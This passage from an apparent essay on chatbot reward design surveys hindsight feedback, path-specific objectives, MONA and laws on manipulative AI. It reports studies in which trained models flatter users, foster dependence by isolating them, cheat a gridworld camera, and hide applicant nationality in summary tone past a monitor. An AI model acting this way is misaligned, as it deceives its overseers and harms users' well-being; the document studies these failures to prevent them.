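| Result | Trained on immediate feedback | Trained on hindsight feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
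| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the choice | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were about equally satisfied at first, so a company that looked only at immediate ratings would have seen no reason to prefer the honest chatbot. This is good evidence that delayed feedback can discourage lies about facts that users soon learn. It is weaker evidence about emotional advice, whose effects take longer to appear and are harder to simulate. Liang and colleagues acknowledge that a simple simulated outcome may not be enough when events unfold in several stages.

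### When a longer view gives a reason to change people

A chatbot may change the person who later fills in a questionnaire about their well-being, whereas it can't change whether their television has 8K resolution. Carroll and colleagues describe Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. An assistant trained to maximise her future satisfaction might learn that soothing her worries about her health works better than encouraging good habits. Alice would then eat badly but feel truly satisfied, and she would report no regret in a survey six months later.

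Rating an agent at the end of each conversation encourages flattery, but gives the agent little to gain from changing a user over months. A survey after six months can expose the flattery, but it also rewards the agent for making a lasting change in Alice's standards. In the dependence model, a companion chatbot that gave more weight to the future likewise gained more from isolating its user.

Measuring things that Alice's opinions can't alter, such as her blood pressure, would help. But these measures are also proxies, and someone has to decide which matter. Another precaution is to use long-term surveys only to compare finished chatbots. Anderson and colleagues suggest starting with evaluation and using follow-ups in training only once researchers have validated them. Choosing the best of five chatbots would still favour one that changes people, but far less strongly than thousands of rounds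 of training would.

### Giving no credit for changing the person

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, try to remove the incentive to manipulate directly. They call a part of the world "delicate" if an agent could easily manipulate it and it is hard to say what state it should be in, as with a person's political beliefs. Their method calculates the agent's reward as if the delicate part had developed as it would have under some default action. The designer therefore doesn't have to decide which beliefs are desirable.

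In one example, an agent wants to reach an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns a reward of 1 and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path, and the agent can push them into the river. An ordinary agent pushes the person and takes the short path. The new method treats the person's position as delicate and calculates rewards as if they were still on the path. Pushing them then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it can still respond to changes that it had no incentive to cause.

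Training for a companion chatbot could treat the user's friendships as delicate. Each message would be rewarded by how much a model predicts it would have pleased the user if the chatbot had left those friendships alone. The chatbot would then earn nothing for the extra pleasure a message gives a user who is lonely and has nothing else to enjoy. In the dependence model with γ = 0.9, if each later message earned the ordinary 1 instead of 3, isolating the user would be worth 9 instead of 27, which is less than the 10 for helping.

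The designer has to separate the feelings the chatbot is supposed to cause from the lasting changes it isn't supposed to exploit, because treating all of the user's feelings as delicate would leave nothing to reward. The designer also needs to know how the user would have developed otherwise. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt show that experiments alone generally can't establish this over several steps, so the method relies on simulations or extra assumptions. *Agent Incentives* (2021), which develops the causal diagrams behind the method, also notes that the designer must know what causes what.

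Removing the incentive to change people doesn't guarantee that they won't change. Farquhar, Carey and Everitt tested their method on a simulated system that recommends articles to ten types of user, who become more interested in whatever they see. Treating preferences as delicate slowed their drift without making the recommendations meaningfully less accurate, but didn't stop it. Even random recommendations changed preferences somewhat. If the articles that interest a user most also radicalise them, a system with no incentive to radicalise users will still do so. If the designer treated anxiety as delicate, the method would also not reward a therapist's chatbot for helping someone become less anxious in the long run.

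### A short horizon with a far-sighted judge

Looking only one step ahead also removes the incentive to prepare a person for later manipulation, but it leaves a tutor with no reason to set a hard exercise that pays off later. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, offer a way round this. Their method, from Google DeepMind, stands for myopic optimisation with non-myopic approval. The agent maximises only

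immediate reward + approval

for its next action. The approval comes from an overseer, who estimates how useful the action will be later. The overseer can look far ahead, but the agent gets no credit for what actually happens later.

Suppose a joke earns a tutoring robot 0.8 in smiles and an exercise earns 0.3. A teacher who expects the exercise to help adds 0.7 to the exercise's reward and nothing to the joke's. The exercise now earns 1.0, so the robot chooses it. If the robot made the child dependent on its jokes, it would gain nothing from the extra smiles next month, and the teacher would presumably disapprove.

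Farquhar, Varma and colleagues tested MONA on tasks where cheating took two or more steps. In one, a language model summarized a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then decided whether to grant the loan using only the summary. In the invented data, nationality predicted the right decision perfectly, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to hide the nationality in the summary's tone. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality didn't detect this. With MONA, the later decision didn't affect the model's reward for writing the summary, and the model did not learn to hide the nationality in its tone.

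In another test, an agent on a grid is supposed to push one box into a hole. A camera ends the game when it sees a box go in, but the agent can cheat by blocking the camera and pushing in a second box. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) confirms from the published data that ordinary training led to cheating 91.5% of the time and that MONA with perfect approval never did. Heath then replaced perfect approval with approval learned from examples. The best version didn't cheat either, but it did what the designer wanted only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. Heath trained these agents for a few thousand steps at most, whereas the original experiment used about a million, so they may have avoided cheating simply because they had learned very little.

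Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, who developed MONA, stress that it can't prevent flattery in a single reply. If the overseer likes flattery, the agent will flatter. Someone other than the user would therefore have to judge the replies of a chatbot that is supposed to please the user. The method may also miss good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Its developers don't recommend it for today's systems, in which they think most cheating can still be detected and corrected.

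Farquhar, Varma and colleagues also disagree with Liang and colleagues about hindsight. In another version of the loan test, a summary's approval depended on what a separate, unchanging copy of the model decided after reading it. The agent again learned to hide nationality in the tone. They conclude that approval should depend on whether a plan seems good to the overseer, not on its results. Hindsight feedback, by contrast, shows the rater the results of a lie, which makes single lies less rewarding. An overseer could learn from research on how people fared after similar advice, as long as the score didn't depend on what happened to this particular user. How well that would work for emotional support is an open question.

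### Is it paternalistic to train for well-being?

A chatbot that refuses to reassure people for their own good may impose its developer's idea of a good life. Jiao and colleagues concede that their ideal of calm objectivity comes from Western traditions, and that other cultures may value harmony and validation more. Anderson and colleagues address this concern by making the well-being mode optional. The chatbot would briefly explain any disagreement by referring to the user's goals or the evidence, and the user could overrule it or switch the mode off. They admit that default settings and labels can still steer people.

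This answers much of the objection for adults who know what they want. If someone asks for help to stop gambling, a chatbot that questions their next bet is holding them to a standard they set. Training for approval isn't neutral either, because it favours whatever people like to hear. But those who most want flattery won't choose an optional mode, and consent settles less when people change their minds. If Alice now wants fast food, letting her overrule the assistant puts her present judgement above her earlier one, though that may be the right choice.

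Children are a harder case because adults routinely make decisions for them. The main objection is then that a company, rather than a parent or teacher, decides when to override a child's wishes. Jiao and colleagues want policymakers to set separate standards for chatbots that minors use.

### What the law covers

Article 5 of the European Union's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. A related ban covers exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation. The Act doesn't ban affective rewards as such, but a company that breaks either ban can be fined up to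 €35 million or 7% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

A company can break the Act's ban on manipulation without intending to distort anyone's behaviour, because the effect is enough. The European Commission recognised in its February 2025 guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques through reinforcement learning from human feedback. A chatbot that had learned to talk addicts into taking drugs could well fall under the ban. De Freitas and colleagues think companion apps' attempts to keep users talking after they say goodbye also fit the Act's description of manipulation, but the ban requires significant harm, and a minute of unwanted conversation is hardly that. Ordinary flattery would usually fall outside the ban for the same reason. Dependence that grows slowly might be covered, though it would be hard to prove what the user would otherwise have decided.

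Article 5 also bans AI systems that infer people's emotions at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. The Commission's guidelines limit this to inferences from biometric data, such as faces and voices. So a company couldn't sell European schools a tutoring robot that is rewarded for pupils' smiles, as the Spanish-teaching robot was. The ban wouldn't cover a tutor that infers a pupil's mood from typed words, or a robot comedian in someone's home. It wouldn't affect training with simulated users either, because no real person's emotions are involved. The Act also exempts systems used only for scientific research.

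California's companion chatbot law, Senate Bill 243, took effect in January 2026. It applies to chatbots that can meet a user's social needs and sustain a relationship over several conversations, but not to customer-service bots. Companies must tell users that the chatbot is an AI if a reasonable person could mistake it for a human, and must have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide. If they know that a user is a minor, they must also remind the user to take a break at least every three hours. People harmed by a violation can sue. The law doesn't restrict what a company may reward in training, so a company could meet all these requirements and still train its chatbot in a way that teaches it to flatter. An early version of the bill would have required companies to take steps against features that encourage greater use, but legislators dropped that provision.

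In September 2026, California's governor signed further laws to protect children online, including limits on chatbot sessions (Lecher, 2026, *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from ‘addictive’ social media*). The laws also penalise technology companies for harm to children (Education Week, 2026, *New California Laws Aim to Protect Kids From Social Media*). Session limits reduce what a chatbot can gain by keeping a child talking. They do less when the chatbot is rewarded for the child's mood at the end of a short conversation, because flattery can improve that mood in a few minutes.

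China's draft rules come closest to regulating the training objective. The Cyberspace Administration of China published them in December 2025 for AI services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally. They would forbid providers from making it a design goal to replace users' social relationships, control their psychology or induce dependence. They would also require reminders after two hours of continuous use and an easy way to leave, which would rule out farewells that make leaving harder. Providers would need users' separate consent to train on their conversations, so they couldn't freely turn users' reactions into rewards. The final wording may differ.

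The ban on design goals would clearly cover a reward for isolating users. It might not cover a reward for comforting users that leads the chatbot to isolate them anyway, since the company could say that dependence was never its goal. The draft partly addresses this by requiring providers to assess users' emotions and dependence and to step in when they detect extreme emotions or addiction. But these assessments require close monitoring of users' feelings, and a company could use the same measurements to train a chatbot to influence those feelings.
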